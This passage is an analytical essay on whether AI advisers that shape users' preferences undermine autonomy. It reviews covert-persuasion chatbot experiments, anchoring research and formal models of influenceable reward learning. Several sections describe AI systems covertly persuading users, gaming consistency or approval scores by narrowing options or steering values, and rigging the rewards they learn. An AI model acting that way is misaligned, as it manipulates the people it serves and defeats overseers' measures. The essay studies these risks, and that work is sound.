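Many people worry more about an AI that slips its opinions into unrelated conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such an AI on 3,160 American voters. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

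| | Covert mentions | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eight weeks | One conversation |
| Typical length of the relevant argument | 54 words in each conversation that had one | 212 words |
| When the researchers measured opinion | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

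The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points, though the shift on the finer three-question scale was just detectable. The covert chatbot had trouble finding opportunities to mention a basic income. Even after the researchers added features that nudged people towards economic topics, 40% of its users never saw it mentioned.

A transcript of the open conversation looks like deliberation, because the chatbot gives arguments, the user answers, and the user changes her mind. The covert method leaves a sentence or two about a basic income in a chat about household budgets, which doesn't look like careful thought. But the open conversation moved people about ten times as far, so an observer who trusted records of reasons would have been more reassured by the method with the larger effect.

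The open conversation was also longer, stayed on the subject and came just before the final questions. Any of these could explain much of the gap, so the result doesn't show that openness made the difference. Among people whose covert chatbot had an opening in the last 24 hours, the shift was about 0.10 standard deviations, roughly three times the overall figure, though people weren't randomly assigned to have late openings.

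In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to give some people a rosier view of it and others a balanced one. The rosier version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is fairly close to the accountant's situation, in which the user raises the subject herself and the adviser leans one way. The result suggests that the covert chatbot mostly lacked conversations about the right topic, which a career adviser has every week.

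Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues report asking people why they held their new opinions, so any judgment about the quality of their reasons is a modest inference from what the persuaders wrote.

How an adviser comes to influence users will depend on what developers train it to do. Velez and colleagues used a model that predicts users' preferences to score replies to the same opening messages under both sets of instructions, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training an adviser on approval may therefore do little to encourage open argument. Training it to change minds would encourage open argument, and would fill users' transcripts with respectable arguments.

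Velez and colleagues find this reassuring, because open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. They have a point about auditors, who can read the transcripts, but the accountant's friends hear only the reasons the accountant gives.

### Is being persuaded a loss of autonomy?

There is a good case against treating persuasion as a kind of contamination, as the discussion has so far. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument is doing what reasons-responsiveness accounts require, and it would be odd if ignoring the argument made her more autonomous. If the accountant's old ambition came from her parents, they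 presumably didn't give her a balanced set of reasons for and against accountancy.

The evidence gives this reading some support. About half of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, so they evidently could resist. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, which suggests that the conversations did not give most people a lasting new opinion.

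This seems right about persuasion as such, but it is weaker on the word "inspect". The accountant can inspect the eight reasons she was given, but to notice that they are lopsided she needs some of the other twelve, which she would have to find elsewhere or think of herself. Some evidence suggests that people do less of this with a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind.

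A barrister also presents only the true facts that help her client, but the jury can still judge for itself because it knows whose side she is on and will hear from the other side. The accountant thought her adviser was impartial, and nobody made the case for accountancy. Telling her which way the adviser leans would remove the first difference, but it might not reduce the adviser's influence much. People rated Velez and colleagues' open chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than an ordinary one, yet it still influenced them. They may have recognised an advocate and thought it had the better case, in which case they were exercising their autonomy. Or recognising an advocate may do little to protect people from its influence. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

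### Questions the judgment has to survive

If the fault lies in what the accountant never considered, a better test would raise some of it. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, gives an account of autonomy along these lines. A person's judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning) if, by her own lights, she would still hold it whichever questions she considered from an appropriate range. If a question helps her towards this equilibrium, the resulting change of mind is her own, whether she thought of the question herself or got it from Socrates or a chatbot.

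Koralus doesn't require people to work through every question, which would be paralysing. They have to respond to the questions that come up and reach a judgment that the rest wouldn't overturn. In one of his examples, a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. He would choose the same after long reflection, so the quick choice is fine. If he instead orders today's most popular dish because a banner makes him afraid of missing out, a few questions about what he wants from dinner would probably change his mind.

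Follow-up questions deal with an adviser's selection of facts much better than a record of reasons does. The accountant's eight reasons may all be sound, but the adviser never mentioned that many new teachers leave the job, and somebody can ask what she would do if she became one of them. If her plan doesn't hold up, her record of reasons was misleading. If it does, she has dealt with something the adviser kept from her, and her friends have learned something they couldn't have learned from her original answer.

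The result then depends on which questions are asked. A judgment that survives some of the questions may not survive all of them, so anyone who can remove questions can make the test easier to pass. An adviser whose developers reward it for plans that hold up under questioning could earn the reward by helping people make better plans. It could also earn it by asking about salary and holidays but not resignations, or by helping people rehearse answers to every awkward question a friend is likely to ask.

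Koralus sees part of this problem. He writes that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", and requires the questioner to seek equilibrium too. His model is a philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the central questions but doesn't mind if she answers them differently. This is an attractive description of a good adviser, but it is less useful as a test because it depends on the adviser's aim. A transcript of good questions looks much the same whether the adviser wanted to examine the plan or to make it look examined.

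Koralus accepts that no inquiry can completely settle which questions are appropriate. Not every question counts. Scientists don't have to rule out that an evil demon is deceiving them, and someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether lovelier friends are dining elsewhere. He leaves the rest to communities of truth-seekers, whose members can often agree on what someone ought to have considered even when they disagree about the answer. The accountant could sensibly borrow questions from teachers, including those who quit, because they know things about the job that she doesn't and no company has trained them to keep her happy with her decision.

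Koralus would also let users own their AI systems and choose among competing sets of questions in a marketplace. This takes the choice away from any single company, which is a substantial benefit. But users would be choosing the questions they are tested on, and a set that leaves most buyers content with their plans would probably outsell one that leads them to return to their old jobs.

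## Does it help to check that preferences are consistent and stable?

The accountant's friends can repeat an old question instead of looking for new ones. They asked her about teaching again in spring and in summer and got the same answer each time. This kind of consistency check takes little effort, and nobody has to decide which considerations she ought to have faced.

"Consistent" can mean several things, though. A person's choices can agree with one another, so that if she prefers teaching to accountancy and accountancy to law, she also prefers teaching to law. Economists call this transitivity, and someone who violates it may be confused or choosing at random. Her wants can also agree with her deeper values and plans. A mismatch may reveal an impulse or a compulsion, like the unwilling addict's craving. Finally, a preference can last, as the accountant's has, which should rule out whims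 and any pressure that has since lifted.

### Choices that fit together

Economists can test exactly whether a shopper's choices are consistent, using only prices and purchases. If she buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less, she reveals a strict preference for the first, since she could have had the other and money left over. Her choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if no chain of these comparisons that includes a strict preference leads from a bundle back to itself.

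In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function fits them. (A utility function gives every bundle a score, and it fits if the shopper always bought the highest-scoring bundle she could afford.) Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof. In one direction it is easy, because a cycle would require some bundle to score higher than itself. In the other, Afriat showed that if there are no cycles, one can always find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that this function fits all of them:

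U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the bundle she bought at prices pₜ, and x is any bundle. The formula uses only prices and quantities, so it can't contain information about how she formed her preferences.

Suppose the accountant spends $140 a month on evening classes, some in tax and some in teaching, and starts using the adviser after February.

| Month | Price of a tax class | Price of a teaching class | Tax classes bought | Teaching classes bought |
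|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $30 | $20 | 4 | 1 |
| February | $20 | $30 | 4 | 2 |
| November | $30 | $20 | 2 | 4 |
| December | $20 | $30 | 1 | 4 |

In January and February she buys four tax classes and spends the rest on teaching. The utility function 10 × min(tax, 4) + teaching fits both months perfectly. The same function with the two subjects swapped fits November and December. An economist who saw only one of these periods would find her choices rational, but would think she was keen on tax if it was the first and planning to teach if it was the second.

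The four months together violate GARP. In January she bought four tax classes and one teaching class when the reverse would have cost only $110. In December she bought the reverse, for $140, when her January bundle would have cost $110. So no single utility function fits all four months, and her tastes probably changed between January and December. We can't tell from the check more precisely when they changed, because the remaining purchases pass if we drop either of those two months. We also can't tell why they changed, because her purchases would have contained the same contradiction if she had got the idea from a week of helping out at her niece's school.

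The test also depends on what she had to choose between. If prices had stayed at their January level, she could have bought four tax classes and one teaching class one month, seven teaching classes the next, kept alternating all year, and still passed. Both bundles cost exactly $140, so her choices would not reveal a strict preference between them.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

A person's choices can be consistent even when they are based on a starting point unrelated to the person's tastes. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments that tried to set people's valuations with irrelevant numbers, known as anchors. In one, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security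 number. Then they gave the most they would pay for it. Any answer could lead to a real purchase.

Students with above-median digits offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they seemed to know which product was worth more but not how much either was worth to them.

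The second experiment included a consistency check. Researchers asked 132 people for the lowest payment they would accept to listen to a piercing noise they had already heard. They first asked some people whether they would do it for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50. The first group then asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer noises. After each price, a computer asked whether the person would accept five cents less or five cents more, and invited her to reconsider if her answers contradicted the price. This forced people to be consistent, but the gap between the groups showed no sign of closing over nine rounds.

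Bidding against other people didn't help either. When groups of six to eight competed to be paid for listening, the bids within each group drew closer together, but around a level that depended on the group's anchor. The average payment was 59 cents a noise in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. The accountant might be falsely reassured in the same way if other users of her adviser shared her preferences.

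Ariely and colleagues think that people make their first choice more or less arbitrarily, remember it, and fit later choices to it. In an experiment with three successive anchors, the first influenced people's final prices more than the last did. If this explanation is right, transitive choices may show only that a person remembers her earlier ones. Someone trying to influence her would then need to shift her valuation only once, early on, because her wish to be consistent would keep her later choices in line with it.

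The anchors changed how much money people wanted for hearing the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. The accountant's preference for teaching over a partnership is also a ranking. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) argue in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad. In those cases, an influencer might reverse rankings too. Such a reversal seems more likely for an unfamiliar experience than for a job the accountant has considered for a year.

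Later researchers have mostly found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Another team repeated the noise experiment and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original, but the blog Data Colada calculated that this replication was too imprecise to tell a sizeable effect from none. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) combined three new experiments with earlier ones and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price people would pay, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the products in the original.

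An anchor seems to have a much larger effect when it looks like information. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.21 for random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the item. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to get a price for a bottle of wine, so that nobody could mistake it for a hint, and found no effect. They also found none across the few earlier studies whose anchors were as plainly random. They excluded social security numbers from this group because about a third of participants in one earlier experiment had thought the number was informative. Li and colleagues count these numbers as random, which may partly explain why their correlation for random anchors isn't zero. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a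 much larger review covering all kinds of numerical judgment, also reports a large effect overall and a reduced or absent one for random numbers.

So the most famous version of the finding, in which a meaningless number determines what people will pay, is doubtful. But if the accountant's adviser mentions a starting salary early on, she has good reason to treat it as information, and the relevant correlation is closer to 0.42. That would account for about 18% of the variation in people's valuations, which leaves plenty of room for their own tastes but is a large effect for one remark.

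### Getting a better score without better thinking

Suppose the developers reward the adviser when users' preferences are consistent. The adviser could earn the reward by helping people notice conflicts among their preferences and think them through, but there are easier ways.

The accountant wants to teach but also cares a lot about financial security, so her want conflicts with her value. Giving up the plan or caring less about security would improve her score equally. An adviser rewarded for the score therefore gains nothing by preserving the value she has held for twenty years over the want she acquired in June. If it is easier to talk her out of worrying about money, training will tend to produce an adviser that does that. Anyone who proposes inner coherence as a design constraint on such systems has to specify whether they may change a person's wants or her values to achieve it.

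An adviser can also keep a user away from experiences that might make her doubt her plan. In a hypothetical case, 30 of every 100 users who spend a day in a classroom waver afterwards, compared with 5 of every 100 who don't. Some of the 30 will drop a plan that would have made them miserable, and others will return to it knowing what to expect. If the adviser is scored on whether users give the same answer in spring and summer, all 30 count against it. A developer who used that score to choose between two versions would keep the one that never suggests the visit.

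Or the adviser can narrow the options. The accountant can't contradict herself about jobs she never has to compare, just as she couldn't violate GARP while prices stayed the same. If every conversation offers her only teaching or the partnership she already dislikes, she will choose teaching every time. She might have been torn if the adviser had mentioned running a school's finances.

Someone who thinks coherence makes a preference one's own would object to some of these cases more than others. If the accountant really stops caring about security, her attitudes now fit together, and on a strict coherence view the adviser has helped her become autonomous. A coherence theorist could say something similar about the missed classroom visit, provided she is now wholehearted. But narrowing the options only hides the conflict among her attitudes without changing them, so even a coherence theorist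 should give no weight to the score.

### Suspiciously steady people

Most people who govern themselves well are ambivalent about something important, and they change their minds. A person might love her job on Monday, look at advertisements for other jobs on Thursday, and be right both times about how she feels. Very high consistency is therefore unusual, and scores at the top of the scale raise the worry of extremal failure, in which a proxy breaks down outside its usual range.

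A perfect stability score can be evidence that a preference is not autonomous. Suppose 1,000 people take the same survey every month for a year, and 200 of them have an adviser that has learned to keep their answers steady. If 60% of those 200 people and 5% of the other 800 give the same answer all twelve times, then 120 people with an adviser and 40 without one get a perfect score. People with an adviser make up a fifth of the group but get three-quarters of the perfect scores.

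The argument depends on these rates, which are invented. Some people are steady because they settled a question long ago, like the father who could never stop caring about his children, so it would be unfair to treat a perfect record as proof of anything. It is a reason to look at how a person has been living and whom she has been talking to. A perfect record would also stop working as a warning if companies knew it was used as one, since an adviser could learn to aim for eleven matching answers out of twelve.

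### How long a change of mind lasts

Experiments with chatbots provide little support for the idea that a preference which lasts for months must be autonomous because the effects of manipulation wear off.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Among the 26 people it pushed in both directions, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale and were 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and were 7.0 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that talked about other things.

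The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their comparison condition also shows how stable ratings ordinarily are. The average rating of acts that people had discussed only with the neutral chatbot barely changed in two weeks, but individuals' ratings varied considerably, with changes that had a standard deviation of about 30% of the starting rating.

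A much more welcome change lasted just as well. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 400 people, reflective conversations with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was the same size two weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a political conversation remained after a month.

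| Source | What the AI did | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Covertly shifted moral judgments | Two weeks | All |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Encouraged intellectual humility | Two weeks | All |
| Velez and colleagues | Gave a rosy view of social media | Three weeks | About 60% |
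| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Argued for a political position | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy | Five to ten months | About 15% |

These experiments used different topics and measures, so the table doesn't show a decay curve. Still, how much of the effect remained seems to have more to do with how long the researchers waited than with whether the influence was good. Judging influence by its durability would mean approving of Teng and colleagues' covert chatbot as readily as the one that taught humility.

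Conversations about conspiracy theories illustrate the same point, and here we can say which changes in belief were for the better. Earlier experiments found that short conversations with an AI can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended this to theories about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk, with suggestive evidence that the effect carried over to people's views of a related event one to two months later. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same method also increased belief among people who were unsure about a theory. Nobody knows how long those false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers had the AI correct its false claims straight afterwards.

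How the corrections work sets them apart. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and their colleagues (2026) found that the conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. They worked even when participants knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, and when it was instructed to inform rather than persuade. If such a correction faded after a year because the person had forgotten the details, it would still have been a respectable way to change her mind.

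The accountant's consistent answers are harder to interpret than any of these results because the experiments mostly measured what remained after the conversations had stopped. She was still talking to her adviser every week when her friends asked her in spring and again in summer. Her preference may have lasted on its own, or the adviser may have kept reinforcing it.

### Catching haste, pressure and confusion

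These checks are much better at exposing problems that nobody has tried to hide. Ioannidis and colleagues asked each person whether she would sell the wine at the price she had rolled, and then asked for the lowest price she would accept. Of the 316 participants, 51 contradicted themselves, for instance by refusing €6 and then saying they would accept €4. Some had probably misunderstood the question or not thought about it, and in a decision with real consequences it would be worth going over it with them again.

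Asking again after a delay is a good way to catch hasty decisions. A person who resigns in a rage may want her job back a few days later, and a cooling-off period does little harm to someone who really wants to leave. Asking in a different setting can expose coercion. If a patient agrees to an operation while her husband is in the room but refuses it after he leaves, the doctor has reason to suspect that he is pressuring her. But if she is afraid of him even when he isn't there, she may give the same answer both times, so a consistent answer doesn't prove that she is choosing freely.

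In these cases the useful evidence comes from a failed check, and even that only justifies another conversation, because people also contradict themselves when they are torn. The accountant hasn't failed any, so her friends can be fairly sure that she isn't confused about the choice and didn't decide in one bad week at the office. They still don't know whether she would want to teach if she had spent the year without the adviser.

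## Can we compare the person with who they would have been without the system?

The friends have no baseline because they don't know what the accountant would have come to want without the adviser. If she would have started teaching anyway, the company's tuning hardly matters. But if she would have made partner and enjoyed it, the adviser may be responsible for her gladness, her reasons and her steady answers.

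Comparing a person with a baseline can separate cases that no examination of the present mind can. Nora and Iris, the psychological twins, have exactly the same values, but without the neurologist, Nora would still have them and Iris would have kept her earlier ones. That difference lies outside both minds, so the neurologist can't remove it by changing Iris more thoroughly. Historical theories of autonomy also use facts outside the present mind, but they need an account of which influences spoil a person's reasoning, while a baseline comparison needs only the outcomes with and without the influencer.

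The drawback is that comparing the two outcomes shows how they differ but not which is better. Suppose the accountant now wants to teach but, without the system, would still want the partnership. Someone has to judge whether wanting to teach is better or worse, and the accountant would have answered differently last January than today.

### Scoring someone who changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this disagreement mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a system that acts step by step. An MDP has states s, actions a, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step from s to s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

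A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a cognitive state, θ, to the standard MDP. θ covers anything in the person that affects how she scores a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R(θ; s, a, s′), because different versions of the same person may score the same step differently.

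The baseline is a policy of doing nothing, under which each possible sequence of the person's cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on has some probability. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is optimal for that objective does so.

Their main example concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Each version of Bob has a view of both actions:

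| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, which is roughly how a recommender trained on clicks works. The first piece of content scores −100, because Bob still has his ordinary preferences. After that he is a conspiracy theorist, and every further piece scores 100. Over n steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(n − 1) and doing nothing earns 10n. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the best policy is to leave him alone. Influence scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten steps, by 800 to 100. By then Bob sincerely approves, and an endorsement report would not reveal a problem.

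The result doesn't depend much on these numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove it for a simple class of models in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any available without changing her, every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough, because a one-time loss can't outweigh a gain that continues indefinitely. Shortening the horizon removes some incentives to change people but creates others. A system scored only on the next click will serve clickbait, because the trust that clickbait destroys affects the score only over a longer horizon.

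Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that time can even favor an influence that nobody wants. In another of the paper's examples, the unchanged person gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Both prefer to be left alone, but because 20 is more than 5, the system scores best by changing her and keeping her changed until the last step. An adviser could likewise raise its score by turning harsh raters into generous ones.

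### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment they use.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Result for Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Influence, over three or more steps | Rewards turning people into higher scorers |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence, even in a single step | Gives earlier selves no say |
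| Initial reward | The person at the start | No influence, unless he starts as a theorist | Can lock people into their old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been by then without the system | No influence | Can't credit improvements on the baseline, and can still cause harm |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, with any departure from the baseline forbidden | No influence | Often permits little except inaction |
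| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, one step at a time | No influence, unless he is already a theorist | Misses later costs |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version she could become, each with a veto | No influence | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is attractive as an objective because hindsight made the ratings of Liang and colleagues' simulated shopper more reliable. But the person judging in hindsight is whoever the system has produced. One piece of conspiracy content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist who rates it 100, while leaving him alone scores 10, so influencing him immediately scores higher. Carroll and colleagues think common methods of training chatbots on human preferences resemble this objective, because people compare answers after reading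 them. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt might accept the final Bob's verdict if he is wholehearted. Even so, that verdict doesn't determine which of two wholehearted Bobs the system should create, unless it is acceptable to create whichever one gives higher ratings.

If we judge the system by the person's initial preferences, it can't score better by changing those preferences, but it can still do a lot of damage. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one, and pulls him back if he recovers by chance. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because a Bob who has never been allowed to recover will ask for the same things again. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences measured at one moment can also misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

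Serving the initial preferences can itself change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further day at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still evaluates outcomes by his original preferences.

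The natural shifts objective uses the baseline most directly. It scores a step at time t by

Σ over θ of P(θₜ = θ | the system does nothing) × R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Suppose that without the adviser there was a 70% chance that the accountant would still want the partnership in June and a 30% chance that she would want to teach. The score for advice given in June would then give 70% weight to the first preference and 30% to the second. This allows her preferences to change at the rate they would have changed anyway. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if nobody had helped him act on it, so the system still makes him a poet. The system also gets no credit for helping people see past the preferences they would otherwise have had.

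Unambiguous desirability avoids having to choose which version of the person should judge a policy. A policy passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, an optimal one can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All three versions of Taylor (stuck, cook and teacher) agree that staying stuck is worst, so an adviser may encourage either career.

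That seems sensible for Taylor, but it lets the adviser pick the career, and a company with a teacher-training college among its clients could steer every undecided user into teaching. The accountant already wanted to be a partner, so she wasn't stuck, and the version of her who wanted that would presumably veto an adviser that talked her out of it. In Bob's case, each version vetoes the other's plans, so the only option left is to do nothing.

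So each objective either permits influence that most people would object to or is too restrictive to be much use. Carroll and colleagues also explain why a cleverer formula may not help. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will be keen on once she has started. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Any rule based only on those numbers must treat them alike, but many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

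One could fairly reply that a better model would include whatever makes the cases different, perhaps that Diana signed up for a trainer or that the conspiracy content is false. But that information has to come from somewhere other than the scores.

### Learning what someone wants without deciding it

Bob's system knew what each version of Bob wanted, but a real adviser has to learn the accountant's preferences from her while also influencing her. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what can go wrong when a system learns its goal while pursuing it.

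They describe a learning process as a rule that turns a history h, meaning everything the system has done and observed, into probabilities P(R | h) for each possible reward function R. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where μ stands for a possible environment. In other words, the right goal depends on what the world is like, and the history only provides evidence about that. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, which means that the system's choice of policy can't change the reward function it should expect to learn, on average. If its choice can change that average, the process is riggable.

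Their running example is a child who settles on a career by asking one parent. Banking will bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

- If the parents are certain to agree with each other, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, since the odds are even whomever the child asks. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent can change the answer.
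- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and so the same best behaviour. Without that condition, an unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and before the toss the program can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. With or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, but the program chooses to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

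Riggable processes are worse. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the reward of 1 for medicine, even though asking her is worse by both a banker's standards and a doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when one can relabel its reward functions so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative by every standard the process might learn.

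A riggable system may also avoid gathering information. In one of their simulations, both parents would have said "doctor". The system could predict this, but as long as it didn't ask, it could count the two careers as equally likely to be right. It went straight for the banker's money and calculated its score as 4.9, when its true score was −0.1. An adviser might similarly never ask the accountant whether she would miss her clients, if the answer could only lower its score.

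They illustrate a remedy with a system that is told to maximize a reward that somebody writes down and puts in an envelope. If the envelope was sealed an hour ago, the system can't influence its contents. If somebody will fill it an hour from now, the system can write its own reward. The remedy is to have the instruction refer to the reward that somebody would have written an hour from now if the system had never been switched on. Anything the system writes is then no evidence of what that reward would have been, so the process is uninfluenceable again.

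This makes the baseline part of the system's goal, which has a considerable drawback. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But an adviser that served only the accountant as she would have been had she never met it would treat everything she said in November as evidence about that version of her, so she could not correct it by telling it that she had changed her mind.

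### Taking away the reason to influence

A less drastic option is to let the system respond to the person the accountant has become, but give it no incentive to make her that way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to do this. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. The accountant's ambitions would be delicate, unlike her exam timetable.

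An ordinary system scores an action a by U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the delicate state that would follow from a. Farquhar and colleagues replace this with U(a, Z(ā)), where ā is some default action. The score then includes every effect of a except those that run through the delicate state, which is held at the value it would have had under ā. If the adviser talked the accountant into teaching and then found her an excellent course, the score would measure the course against the ambitions she would have had otherwise, so the persuasion would add nothing to the score.

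They illustrate this with a robot carrying out an errand to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1, because most of the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot can get through only by pushing him into the river. An ordinary robot pushes him. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation assumes that he is still on the path, where the short way is worthless, so the robot goes round. If he falls in for some other reason, the robot does take the short way. (One hopes that a later version would stop to help.)

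The method removes an incentive without forbidding every effect, so it is more usable than the objective that rules out any departure from the baseline, but the effects can still happen. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three ways of setting the default all slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted, though, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random.

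The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. There is less reason to assume such stability when a person spends a year in private conversations with an adviser that, like Yang and colleagues' models, may flatter people without any incentive to.

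Also, experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step, however many people take part. A designer has to calculate them in a simulation or add further assumptions, and either approach requires a good model of how the accountant's mind works.

### Asking beforehand

None of these methods distinguishes a welcome change from an unwelcome one. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make this criticism of path-specific objectives and penalties for unnatural shifts, and write that causal analysis "alone won't cut it." One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender changed his taste, he would benefit, but a comparison with a baseline would classify the change as interference.

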